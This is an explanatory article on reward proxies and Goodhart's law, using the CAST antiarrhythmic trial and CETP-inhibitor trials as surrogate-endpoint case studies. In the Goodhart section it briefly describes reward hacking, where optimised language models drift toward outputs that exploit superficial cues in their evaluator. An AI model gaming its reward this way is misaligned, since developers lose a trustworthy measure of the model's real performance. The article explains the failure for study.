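# Reward proxies that fail when the mechanism linking them to outcomes changes

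## What a reward proxy is and how its link to the outcome can break

A reward proxy is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimise because the outcome they want is slow, costly or impossible to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare, and people use step counts as a proxy for health. The philosopher Neth gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and describes several ways a proxy can relate to the outcome. Some proxies leave out features of the outcome that are hard to measure. Others include every feature but weigh them too simply, and some measure a different thing that happens to correlate with the outcome.

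Medical researchers call their proxies surrogate endpoints. Examples include tumour progression as a stand-in for death from cancer, and counts of CD4 immune cells as a stand-in for death from AIDS (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, 2023). Trials using these stand-ins need fewer patients and less time. When developers train language models, the proxy is a score they build from human ratings, other models' labels or automatic checks, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

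The outcome is whatever the designers want, such as survival, lasting benefit to users or working software. A policy is the rule by which a system, doctor or platform chooses its actions. Optimising a proxy means replacing one policy with another that scores higher on it. The evidence that the proxy tracks the outcome usually comes from when the old policy was in use.

That evidence can mislead in two ways. An input shift is a change in how common different inputs are, while the outcome still depends on the proxy and the inputs in the same way. Suppose a walking programme does well in a mixed group, mostly office workers, and then moves to a town of pensioners, who benefit less from the same number of steps. The average benefit falls, but anyone who had recorded benefit by age could have calculated the fall beforehand. A mechanism change is a change in how the outcome depends on the proxy,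 given the recorded inputs. People of the same age who walk the same number of steps now get a different benefit, and the old records can't be used to calculate the change.

The diagram has an arrow wherever one quantity can influence another.

```
                  recorded inputs X
                    |            |
                    v            v
action A ------> proxy M --> outcome Y <---+
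   |                ^            ^         |
   |                |            |         |
   +-----------> unrecorded causes U       |
   |                                       |
   +---------------------------------------+
```

Sometimes the proxy itself affects the outcome, as when high blood pressure damages arteries. In other cases the arrow from M to Y is missing. A test score doesn't affect a pupil's later work, but the two correlate because both depend on mastery of the subject, one of the causes in U. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* diagrams three cases in medicine. In the ideal case, the whole effect of a treatment on survival runs through the surrogate. In the second, the treatment also affects survival directly, and in the third, it affects the surrogate and survival separately. Surrogate and survival can correlate strongly in all three, so a doctor cannot tell from the correlation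 alone which diagram applies.

### Bypass, side effect and changed link

Step counting can illustrate all three kinds of mechanism change. One is a bypass, in which an action raises the proxy without acting through the causes of the outcome. For example, someone who clips a step counter to a dog's collar gets a high count without exercising.

A side effect occurs when an action affects the outcome in a way that the proxy does not record. For example, the walker takes every step that the counter records but makes time for the walking by sleeping an hour less.

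In a changed link, the relationship between the proxy and the outcome itself changes, because people adapt or the environment works by different rules. For example, the walker might move to a city with badly polluted air. The steps are still real and the rest of the day is the same, but each thousand steps does less good than before.

The three do different amounts of damage. A pure bypass makes the proxy uninformative and wastes the effort put into it, but leaves the outcome roughly unchanged. A side effect can make the outcome worse than it was at the start, even though the proxy is accurate about what it measures.

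Side effects are also hard to avoid when resources are limited and the proxy covers only part of what matters. Neth analyses a model of this that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, value depends on several features of the world, the proxy counts only some of them, and every feature takes resources to produce. If more of any counted feature always raises the proxy, then maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because resources used on uncounted features could have gone to counted ones. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, under the constraint that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. Starting from (3, 3), where the true value is 6, maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where the true value is about 4.25. The highest true value possible under the constraint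 is about 6.6, near (3.32, 3.32).

If the same optimisation starts at (2, 2), worth 4, it ends at the same corner, which is slightly better than the start. Neth takes this as an objection to the original, more sweeping argument, because whether optimisation that neglects a feature does net harm depends on how much of that feature there was at the start and how low it can go.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

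The idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only some of these involve a change in the mechanism linking the proxy to the outcome. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) includes the split in a summary of earlier work on agents that optimise a proxy.

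The main difference between these failures is that regressional and extremal failures need only selection, while causal failures need an intervention. An employer who picks the hundred highest scorers from an existing pool of applicants doesn't change the applicants or what a given score means. Coaching applicants for the test is an intervention, and it may change what a score means.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_G² and σ², then an item with proxy value m has an expected goal value of m·σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ²), which is half of m when the variances are equal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The mechanism linking the proxy to the goal does not change, since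 the formula holds before and after selection. A designer who knows the formula will predict the result correctly on average.

A proxy can fail badly even when the mechanism linking it to the goal stays the same, because stricter selection on a noisy proxy can do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka in which the effect of stricter selection depends on how often the noise takes extreme values compared with the goal. If extreme values are more common in the goal, stricter selection keeps helping. As they become more common in the noise, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero, which makes further selection useless. In worse cases the correlation turns negative, and further selection lowers the expected value of the goal.

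Extremal Goodhart is harder to classify. It occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range with few or no earlier observations, where the old relation does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In model insufficiency, one rule governs the whole range, but the designers fitted a simplified form of it, such as a straight line through part of a curve. In a change of regime, the rule is different beyond some threshold, as the relation between height and wind speed is above the atmospheric boundary layer. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, something similar happens in language models when strong optimisation moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

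By the definitions above, both versions are input shifts, because the relation over the full range stayed the same and only the position on it moved. But calling them input shifts assumes a fact about a region nobody had observed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of changed dependence has no definite value when the new data include inputs outside the range of the old, because the old data don't determine a success rate there for comparison. They restore a definite value by comparing each new input with nearby old ones. This convention is sensible, but its result depends on an assumption about what counts as near. The line between input shift and mechanism change is therefore partly a matter of choice for extremal failures.

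Causal Goodhart is the type that directly involves a mechanism change, because the regulator's own action alters the relation between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases. In the first, the regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. In the second, the regulator fixes an intermediate variable through which the goal used to influence the metric, which makes the two independent. Both of these are bypasses. In the third, the regulator intervenes on a shared cause. For example, two tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests, and a teacher who drills everyone in test-taking removes part of the reason the scores agreed. Both scores may well have risen, so the metric has become less informative without anyone being worse off.

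None of these three drawings has an arrow directly from the action to the goal, so side effects fit only the general definition of the type. Another of the paper's examples comes close to a changed link. A windmill builder relies on a model of local wind speeds, but once there are enough windmills, they slow the wind. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi confirm the broader point for machine learning. They find that a model that learns on a causal structure without accounting for it can make the metric and the goal diverge.

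In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Breeding was negligible when officials took dead cobras as a sign of fewer live ones, but the bounty made it profitable. This is a bypass carried out by other people. Adversaries can also exploit noise or push the metric to an extreme, and then the mechanism need not change. Classifying a case as adversarial therefore identifies who caused the damage, but whether the link broke depends on how they caused it.

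*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts the cases differently. It traces all Goodhart failures to mistaken beliefs about a causal diagram and assigns regressional Goodhart to a direct connection from the intervention to the measure, which would make this kind of failure a bypass. The two accounts differ because Mateusz has someone intervening throughout, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator only selects. The distinction can be hard to draw for a system that searches over its own actions, because choosing the highest-scoring of many plans looks like selection, but the system then carries out the chosen plan.

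### Splitting a shortfall into two parts

Suppose a site publishes items, each with a high or low score, and an item succeeds if it solves the reader's problem. In training, 40% of items score high. High scorers succeed at a rate of 0.8 and low scorers at 0.3, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. Optimisation then raises the share of high scorers to 90%. If the success rates for each group stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. But the success rate among high scorers drops to 0.45, so the overall rate falls to 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.435, which is below the original 0.50.

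Write p for the share of each group and r for its success rate, with 0 for before and 1 for after. Then, adding over the groups,

change in success = Σ (p₁ − p₀) × r₀ + Σ p₁ × (r₁ − r₀).

The left-hand sum is the change due to changed frequencies, and the right-hand sum is the change due to changed dependence. Here they are +0.25 and −0.315, which add up to the observed −0.065. The forecast already allowed for the new frequencies, so the shortfall against it, 0.75 − 0.435 = 0.315, comes entirely from changed dependence. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies the same split to the errors of predictive models. Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, to explain disparities between groups, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out.

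The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. If we change the rates first and keep the old frequencies, the dependence part is only 0.4 × (−0.35) = −0.14 and the frequency part is +0.075. The total is still −0.065. The formula above weights the change in rates by the new frequencies, which suits explaining why a forecast failed.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare the rates on a population made up mostly of cases that are common in both the training and final populations. In the present example, their preferred weights would make about 76% of this population high scorers. Moving from the training population to this one contributes +0.182, the change in rates contributes −0.267, and moving from this one to the final population contributes +0.020. Another advantage of their method is that it never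 compares rates for cases that occur in only one of the two original populations.

Separating the two parts is useful because they call for different repairs. Cai and colleagues study a model that predicts employment from demographic data. The model is trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 61% when it is used in Maryland. If the drop occurs only because Maryland has more people whose employment the model predicts poorly, giving such people more weight in the West Virginia data may help. If people with the same demographics have different chances of a job in the two states, the remedy is to collect data from Maryland or add variables that account for the difference.

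### What counts as a mechanism change depends on the records

Those further variables can turn one kind of failure into the other. Suppose experts' high-scoring items succeed at a rate of 0.9 and novices' at 0.4, and neither rate changes. In training, experts wrote 80% of the high-scoring items, so the overall success rate was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Novices then learn to write items that score well, and the experts' share drops to 10%. The overall rate falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, the same fall as in the example above.

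| Group | Share of all items before | Share after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, expert | 32% | 9% | 0.9 |
| High score, novice | 8% | 81% | 0.4 |
| Low score | 60% | 10% | 0.3 |

The same change can be correctly described as an input shift or a mechanism change, depending on which variables the analyst records. An analyst who records expertise sees only an input shift, and the old rates combined with the new shares give the correct result, 0.081 + 0.324 + 0.030 = 0.435. An analyst who records only the score sees the success rate of high scorers fall sharply and reports a mechanism change.

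*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives a medical example. Obesity generally predicts heart disease, so a model trained on the general population may learn to rely on it. The relation between weight and heart disease differs in a rehabilitation centre full of former smokers, who are often underweight and at high risk. If smoking is the only difference between the two populations, recording it restores a stable relation. Srivastava and colleagues therefore asked people for further reasons why each training example might have its label, and used the answers as a rough substitute for the missing variable. Accuracy improved by 5 to 10% on a digit-recognition task with rotated images, and by 1.5 to 5% on records of New York police stops.

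*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in how common its values are can alter the frequencies of the inputs and the apparent dependence of the outcome on them at once. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicts that it falls as the input rises. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions.

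The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from a changed success rate. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proves that a shift in a conditional distribution can be interpreted as a change in the underlying causal process if there are no unobserved common causes and the analyst has adjusted for the variables relevant to that process. Mateusz goes further, arguing that, strictly speaking, intervening on a variable can't change a causal diagram, and that when it seems to, the diagram was missing something.

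Recording another variable makes a mechanism change predictable only if the old data contain enough cases of the kind that is about to become common. The expert example meets this condition because the training data already included a small number of novices, whose success rate was known. Suppose instead that a test's questions leak for the first time. An examiner could add a column for "saw the questions beforehand", and the leak would then formally be an input shift. But every earlier entry in that column would be "no", so the old data would not show the success rate of people who had seen the questions.

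### The surrogate paradox

In medical statistics, the surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, or proxy, that is positively related to the outcome, yet harms the outcome itself. The treatment therefore looks beneficial until the outcome is known. Even a strong correlation does not rule this out. According to the review of earlier work in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association does not guarantee that a treatment affects the surrogate and the outcome in the same direction. Statisticians have since found conditions that do rule out the paradox.

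Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations in which it can occur. One is a side effect, where the treatment directly harms the outcome more than it helps through the surrogate. Another is a bypass, where an unmeasured factor drives both the surrogate and the outcome, so raising the surrogate by other means does not bring the benefit expected from their correlation. For a bypass to cause harm, there must also be something else, such as a surrogate that is itself slightly damaging when the unmeasured factor is held fixed.

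In the remaining situation, which requires neither, the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in others. Suppose a blood marker has no effect on health in half of all patients, while in the other half each point adds one unit of health. A drug raises the marker by 10 points in the first group and lowers it by 2 points in the second. On average, the marker rises by 4 points and health falls by 1 unit. The relationship between the marker and health stays the same within each group, so researchers could have predicted the harm from a trial that recorded each patient's group.

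## The CAST trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a real example of the surrogate paradox, which in this case was caused by a side effect. The trial began in 1987 and compared three drugs with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. All three drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which doctors had taken as a warning of sudden death, but two of them more than doubled the death rate.

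### Extra beats as a proxy for sudden death

After a heart attack, the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, often contract early. Many patients don't notice these extra beats, but DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that having more of them was associated with a fourfold higher death rate. In *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the US National Institutes of Health estimated that 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly.

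Doctors had some reason to think that the extra beats were more than a sign of a badly damaged heart. The cardiologist Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that frequent extra beats predicted death even among patients with the same ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. The association therefore remained after researchers allowed for heart damage, the most obvious common cause of extra beats and death.

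Many doctors acted on it. American regulators had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors prescribed them much more widely. In a survey from before the results came out, about half of the 252 cardiologists who replied gave antiarrhythmic drugs of some kind to patients like those in CAST, although beta blockers, an older class, were the most common first choice. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by April 1989. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs could themselves cause arrhythmias.

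### A trial of patients who responded to the drugs

The trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. The patients' average age was 61 and their average ejection fraction was 40%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). A healthy heart's ejection fraction is usually well over 50%.

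Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, on each patient until one worked. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomised to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to a matching placebo. Patients whose arrhythmias got worse on the drugs, or who could not tolerate them, were excluded. Of the 2,309 people in this run-in period, 1,727 (75%) qualified, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989).

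This design favoured the drugs. Everyone who received one in the main trial had already responded as doctors intended, and the people whom the drugs visibly harmed had already left. The placebo patients had passed the same test, so the arms differed systematically only in whether patients kept taking the drug.

The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients. They expected 11% of the placebo group to die suddenly within three years and hoped to detect a 30% reduction. Their statistical test was one-sided, so it could confirm a benefit but not a harm. DeMets and Friedman explain that the aim was not to prove harm, and that a monitoring board was unlikely to let a trial run long enough to prove it. The trial's board still added a boundary for harm before enrolment began, though it did not expect to need it.

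### More deaths on the drugs

In September 1988 the board saw the first results, without knowing which arm was which. Three patients had died suddenly in one arm and 19 in the other. The board decided that 22 deaths were too few to act on. By April 1989, patients taking encainide or flecainide had fared much worse than those taking placebo, and the board recommended stopping both drugs, although only 15% of the expected events had occurred.

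Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average. The *Preliminary report* gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests together totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6.

The final analysis covered 1,498 patients, with 857 in the comparison of encainide with placebo and 641 in that of flecainide with placebo.

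| Event | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia | 38 | 15 |
| Other cardiac death | 15 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac death | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 56 | 25 |
| Cardiac arrest, patient revived | 7 | 1 |

DeMets and Friedman's text gives 63 deaths against 26, but their table shows that these totals include the eight patients whom doctors revived. The difference between the arms is large with or without those patients. Non-fatal events, such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, were about equally common in both arms, so a doctor watching for them would have had little warning of the extra deaths.

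It is unclear how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak of the drugs' use. But national deaths from coronary disease fell throughout the 1980s, and a statistical analysis of the figures appears to rule out even 6,000 extra deaths a year.

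Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and the early trend slightly favoured it. For this second phase, CAST-II, the investigators lowered the ejection fraction limit, allowed higher doses and enrolled patients sooner after their heart attacks, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. They also added a placebo group to the two-week run-in period, during which 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly. The board stopped the trial in the summer of 1991, when the chance of showing a long-term benefit had fallen below 10%.

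The first CAST had no placebo group in its run-in period, so nobody could tell whether encainide and flecainide had also killed people in the first weeks. DeMets and Friedman say only that the death rate in that period seemed higher than expected. The comparison in the table excludes any such deaths.

### How the same drug action can suppress beats and cause fatal rhythms

Each heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity that spreads as sodium channels open in one heart cell after another. Once a cell has fired, it can't fire again until enough of its channels have recovered. Encainide and flecainide block these channels and delay their recovery. An early stimulus is then less likely to cause an extra beat, because the cells it reaches may still be recovering.

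The delay also makes it easier for an extra beat to start a dangerous rhythm. If the cells on one side of an early stimulus have recovered and those on the other side have not, the wave it triggers can travel in only one direction. The wave may then loop back and repeatedly excite the tissue where it began, which cardiologists call re-entry.

*Proarrhythmic Response to Sodium Channel Blockade* (Starmer, Lastra and colleagues, 1991) simulated the process in a strip of heart tissue about four centimetres long. Without a drug, a stimulus could set off a one-way wave only during a 6-millisecond window, which opened 338 milliseconds after the last normal beat. With a drug that was slow to leave the channels, the window opened 341 milliseconds later and lasted 38 milliseconds. The delay helps the patient because stimuli before the window have no effect, but the longer window is dangerous because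 any extra beat that still occurs is more likely to fall inside it. Both changes grew as fewer channels were available, so in this model a drug that suppresses more beats also makes the remaining ones more dangerous.

The simulation does not fully explain the deaths. It implies that moricizine, which leaves the channels within about a second, should be much safer than encainide and flecainide, which take 15 to 20 seconds. Yet moricizine also killed patients in the first two weeks. The drugs' effect may also have depended on a poor blood supply to the heart. About 21% of patients in each arm had a cardiac event within a year, but those events were fatal for 55 patients on the drugs and 17 on placebo. Some of the excess deaths were from shock after a new heart attack rather than from arrhythmia. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker,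 2017) lists slowed conduction, later loss of blood supply and a build-up of the drug as possible contributors.

On any of these accounts, the harm was a side effect. The drugs reduced the number of extra beats, but they also killed patients through a separate mechanism.

CAST measured only the net result. Suppressing irregular heartbeats may have saved some patients while the drugs killed a larger number, or it may have saved nobody. DeMets and Friedman conclude that suppression may be important but "is clearly not sufficient".

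### Why input shift does not explain the deaths

The patients had survived a heart attack, their hearts pumped weakly, and they had frequent extra beats. Extra beats had predicted death in such patients.

Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found that CAST's placebo group had an unusually low rate of arrhythmic death, similar to that of heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia in previous trials. Perhaps people whose extra beats respond easily to a drug are already at lower risk. If so, selecting them for the trial left fewer deaths for the drugs to prevent.

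But this can't explain why the drugs did harm. Randomisation gave both arms the same mix of patients, so anything unusual about them affected both death rates. If extra beats had been meaningless in this group, suppressing them would have made no difference. If the drugs had achieved the hoped-for 30% reduction, the preliminary data would have shown about six arrhythmic deaths or arrests on the drugs, against nine on placebo, but there were 33 on the drugs. A low count of extra beats had been a good sign in earlier patients, but patients whose count was lowered by a drug died more often than similar patients whose extra beats went untreated.

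### What doctors knew before the trial

Doctors knew that these drugs could provoke arrhythmias. In *Drug conversion of nonsustained ventricular tachycardia* (1982), researchers electrically stimulated the hearts of 83 patients who had episodes of rapid ventricular rhythm, both with and without various drugs. In 11 patients, a drug turned a brief episode into a sustained one, and encainide did so in seven. The patients' spontaneous arrhythmias had looked well controlled, so the proxy was already misleading. In a 1985 survey, *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, 98% of the 65 respondents had seen antiarrhythmic drugs worsen a patient's arrhythmia. The official labelling of encainide and flecainide also mentioned the risk.

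Most experts thought the danger was small for patients like those in CAST, because provoked arrhythmias seemed to be mainly a problem for people who already had sustained dangerous rhythms. Pratt and Moye report that the manufacturers' records, which covered more than 3,000 patients, showed no sign of the effect that CAST found.

Such records are hard to interpret without a placebo group, because heart patients often get worse even without these drugs. In the placebo group of CAST's pilot study, 19% of patients had a serious event within a year that doctors could have blamed on an antiarrhythmic drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). Extra beats also became less frequent in that group, so a doctor who saw the count fall after giving a drug would have credited the drug with some improvement that was going to happen anyway.

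The pilot study was too small to measure an effect on deaths. It divided 502 patients among four drugs and a placebo, or about 100 per group (NIH's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*). At the death rates later seen in CAST, about three of 100 patients on placebo and eight of 100 on a drug would have died after ten months, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The pilot study found fewer adverse effects on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the organisers took its results as encouraging.

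A stronger warning went unpublished until 1993. In 1980 the British physician John Hampton and colleagues gave lorcainide, a drug in the same class as flecainide, or a placebo to 95 patients who had just had a heart attack. Hampton (2015), writing for the James Lind Library, recalls that lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but that 9 of the 48 patients taking it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers put this down to chance because they had planned the trial to measure arrhythmias and the overall death rate was about what they had expected. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than 2 of 100 such trials. Several journals rejected the paper.

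Testing Treatments reports that by 1983 a systematic review of published trials had found no evidence that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths, except for beta blockers, which did save lives after heart attacks. Hampton's group had lost interest in beta blockers because it found in 1979 that they had little or no effect on arrhythmias. By relying on this proxy, researchers had passed over a treatment that worked in favour of one that probably killed patients.

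### What a causal diagram could have shown

A cardiologist could have drawn this diagram in 1987 from published knowledge.

```
drug --------> extra beats --------> sudden death
  |                 ^                  ^     ^
  |                 |                  |     |
  |           heart damage ------------+     |
  |                 |                        |
  |                 v                        |
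  +--------> provoked arrhythmia ------------+
```

The lower path from the drug to death bypasses the extra beats, so a drop in their number could not show whether the drug saved lives. The arrows from heart damage also mean that some of the association between extra beats and death might come from damage that ejection fraction does not capture, and suppressing the beats would not remove that part of the risk. Heart damage also makes the drugs more likely to provoke arrhythmias, so the patients at most risk from their disease might also be at most risk from the drugs.

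The diagram alone does not show whether the net effect is good or bad, because the upper path may prevent deaths while the lower one causes them. The investigators planned the trial around a 30% reduction in an 11% risk of sudden death over three years, which would save 3.3 patients in every 100, or about one per 100 each year. If the drugs provoked slightly more than one fatal arrhythmia per 100 patients a year, they would do more harm than good. The pilot study could not detect one extra death in a group of 100, and the manufacturers' data on 3,000 patients could not rule out that rate without a comparable untreated group. The actual excess of arrhythmic deaths and arrests was 3.3 per 100 in ten months.

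The only way to learn whether the drugs raised or lowered mortality was therefore to randomise patients and count deaths, as the CAST investigators did. They wrote in their preliminary report that nobody yet knew whether antiarrhythmic treatment reduced the risk of sudden death. Doctors made a mistake by treating so many patients before finding out.

Knowing more about the mechanism also did not let researchers reliably predict whether the next drug would help or harm patients. Re-entry needs a loop of tissue long enough for the cells at its start to recover before the wave returns. In theory, a drug that lengthens recovery without slowing the wave should prevent re-entry. D-sotalol lengthens recovery by blocking potassium channels instead of sodium channels. Lane and Tinker describe SWORD, a later trial of d-sotalol in heart attack survivors with weakened hearts. The investigators stopped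 it early, after 5.0% of patients on d-sotalol had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

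## Raising HDL cholesterol with CETP inhibitors

CAST could not show whether suppressing extra heartbeats was itself beneficial, because the drugs that suppressed them also killed patients. Researchers have come closer to separating the effect of raising HDL cholesterol from the drugs' other effects, because they have tested four drugs that raise it by inhibiting CETP. Torcetrapib, the first, increased deaths. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib made no clear difference to heart disease. Anacetrapib prevented some heart attacks, probably because it also lowered LDL cholesterol.

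### HDL, LDL and the protein CETP

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles can lodge in artery walls and build up the plaques that cause heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles pick up cholesterol from tissues and carry it back to the liver, so doctors had a plausible reason to think HDL protects arteries.

Blood tests measure the cholesterol carried by LDL and HDL particles, and the two measurements predict heart attacks in opposite directions. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) pooled studies that had followed more than 25,000 people. An increase of one standard deviation in LDL cholesterol was associated with 1.54 times the odds of a heart attack, and an increase of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol with 0.62 times the odds.

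Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and very low-density (VLDL) particles in exchange for triglyceride, another fat. Blocking CETP leaves more cholesterol in HDL, and the stronger CETP-blocking drugs also lower LDL. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019) trace interest in such drugs to 1990 in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. That year, researchers in Japan described people with no measurable CETP, very high HDL and slightly low LDL. Blocking CETP also reduced artery disease in rabbits.

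### Four outcome trials

Each trial compared a CETP inhibitor with a placebo in patients at high risk of heart disease, most of whom also took a statin, the standard drug for lowering LDL. The figures below come from Armitage and colleagues. Apolipoprotein B is a protein in LDL and VLDL particles, so its level indicates how many of them are in the blood. The main outcome was a combination of events, such as coronary death, heart attack and stroke, that varied by trial. The hazard ratio is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo.

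| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Apolipoprotein B | Main events, drug and placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +70% | −28% | −15% | 6.2%, 5.0% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, Dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +27% | 0% | 0% | 8.3%, 8.0% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +132% | −37% | −19% | 12.9%, 12.8% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
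| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −41% | −18% | 10.8%, 11.8% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

The ILLUMINATE investigators had planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. By then 93 patients had died on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo. More patients died on torcetrapib than on placebo from cardiovascular causes (49 against 35), cancer (24 against 14) and infection (9 against 0).

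The trials of dalcetrapib and evacetrapib also ended early, after 31 and 26 months, because they had little chance of showing a benefit. REVEAL ran for four years, and the benefit of anacetrapib appeared only after the first two. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reports that the absolute reduction in coronary events doubled in the two years or so after patients stopped taking the trial drug. Anacetrapib builds up in body fat and can remain in the blood for years, which may partly explain the later benefit. Its maker, Merck, decided not to apply for approval.

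### Two explanations of torcetrapib's harm

Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol but harmed patients, another case of the surrogate paradox. One explanation is that the causes of better outcomes bypass HDL. People with high HDL may have fewer heart attacks because they exercise more or have lower triglycerides, and blocking CETP would raise a patient's HDL without providing those other advantages.

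A side effect of torcetrapib may instead explain the harm. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg on torcetrapib and 0.9 mm Hg on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). Torcetrapib also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium.

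The later trials count against two simple explanations of torcetrapib's results. If the drug had only raised HDL cholesterol while bypassing the mechanism that links HDL to heart disease, it would have been harmless, or slightly useful because it lowered LDL. If a side effect were the whole explanation, similar drugs without it should have prevented many heart attacks.

None of the three later drugs increased deaths, and none raised systolic blood pressure by more than 1.2 mm Hg. The harm therefore seems specific to torcetrapib. Laboratory work supports this, since torcetrapib raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, and made cultured adrenal cells release more aldosterone and cortisol.

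It is less clear how torcetrapib killed people. Armitage and colleagues think the rise in blood pressure probably outweighed any benefit from the change in cholesterol. But among patients taking the drug, 0.9% of those whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died, compared with 1.5% of the rest. Deaths were more common in patients with larger falls in potassium. These comparisons are weak evidence because the investigators made them after the trial, between groups they had not randomised. Higher blood pressure also does not readily explain the deaths from cancer and infection, although there were few of these.

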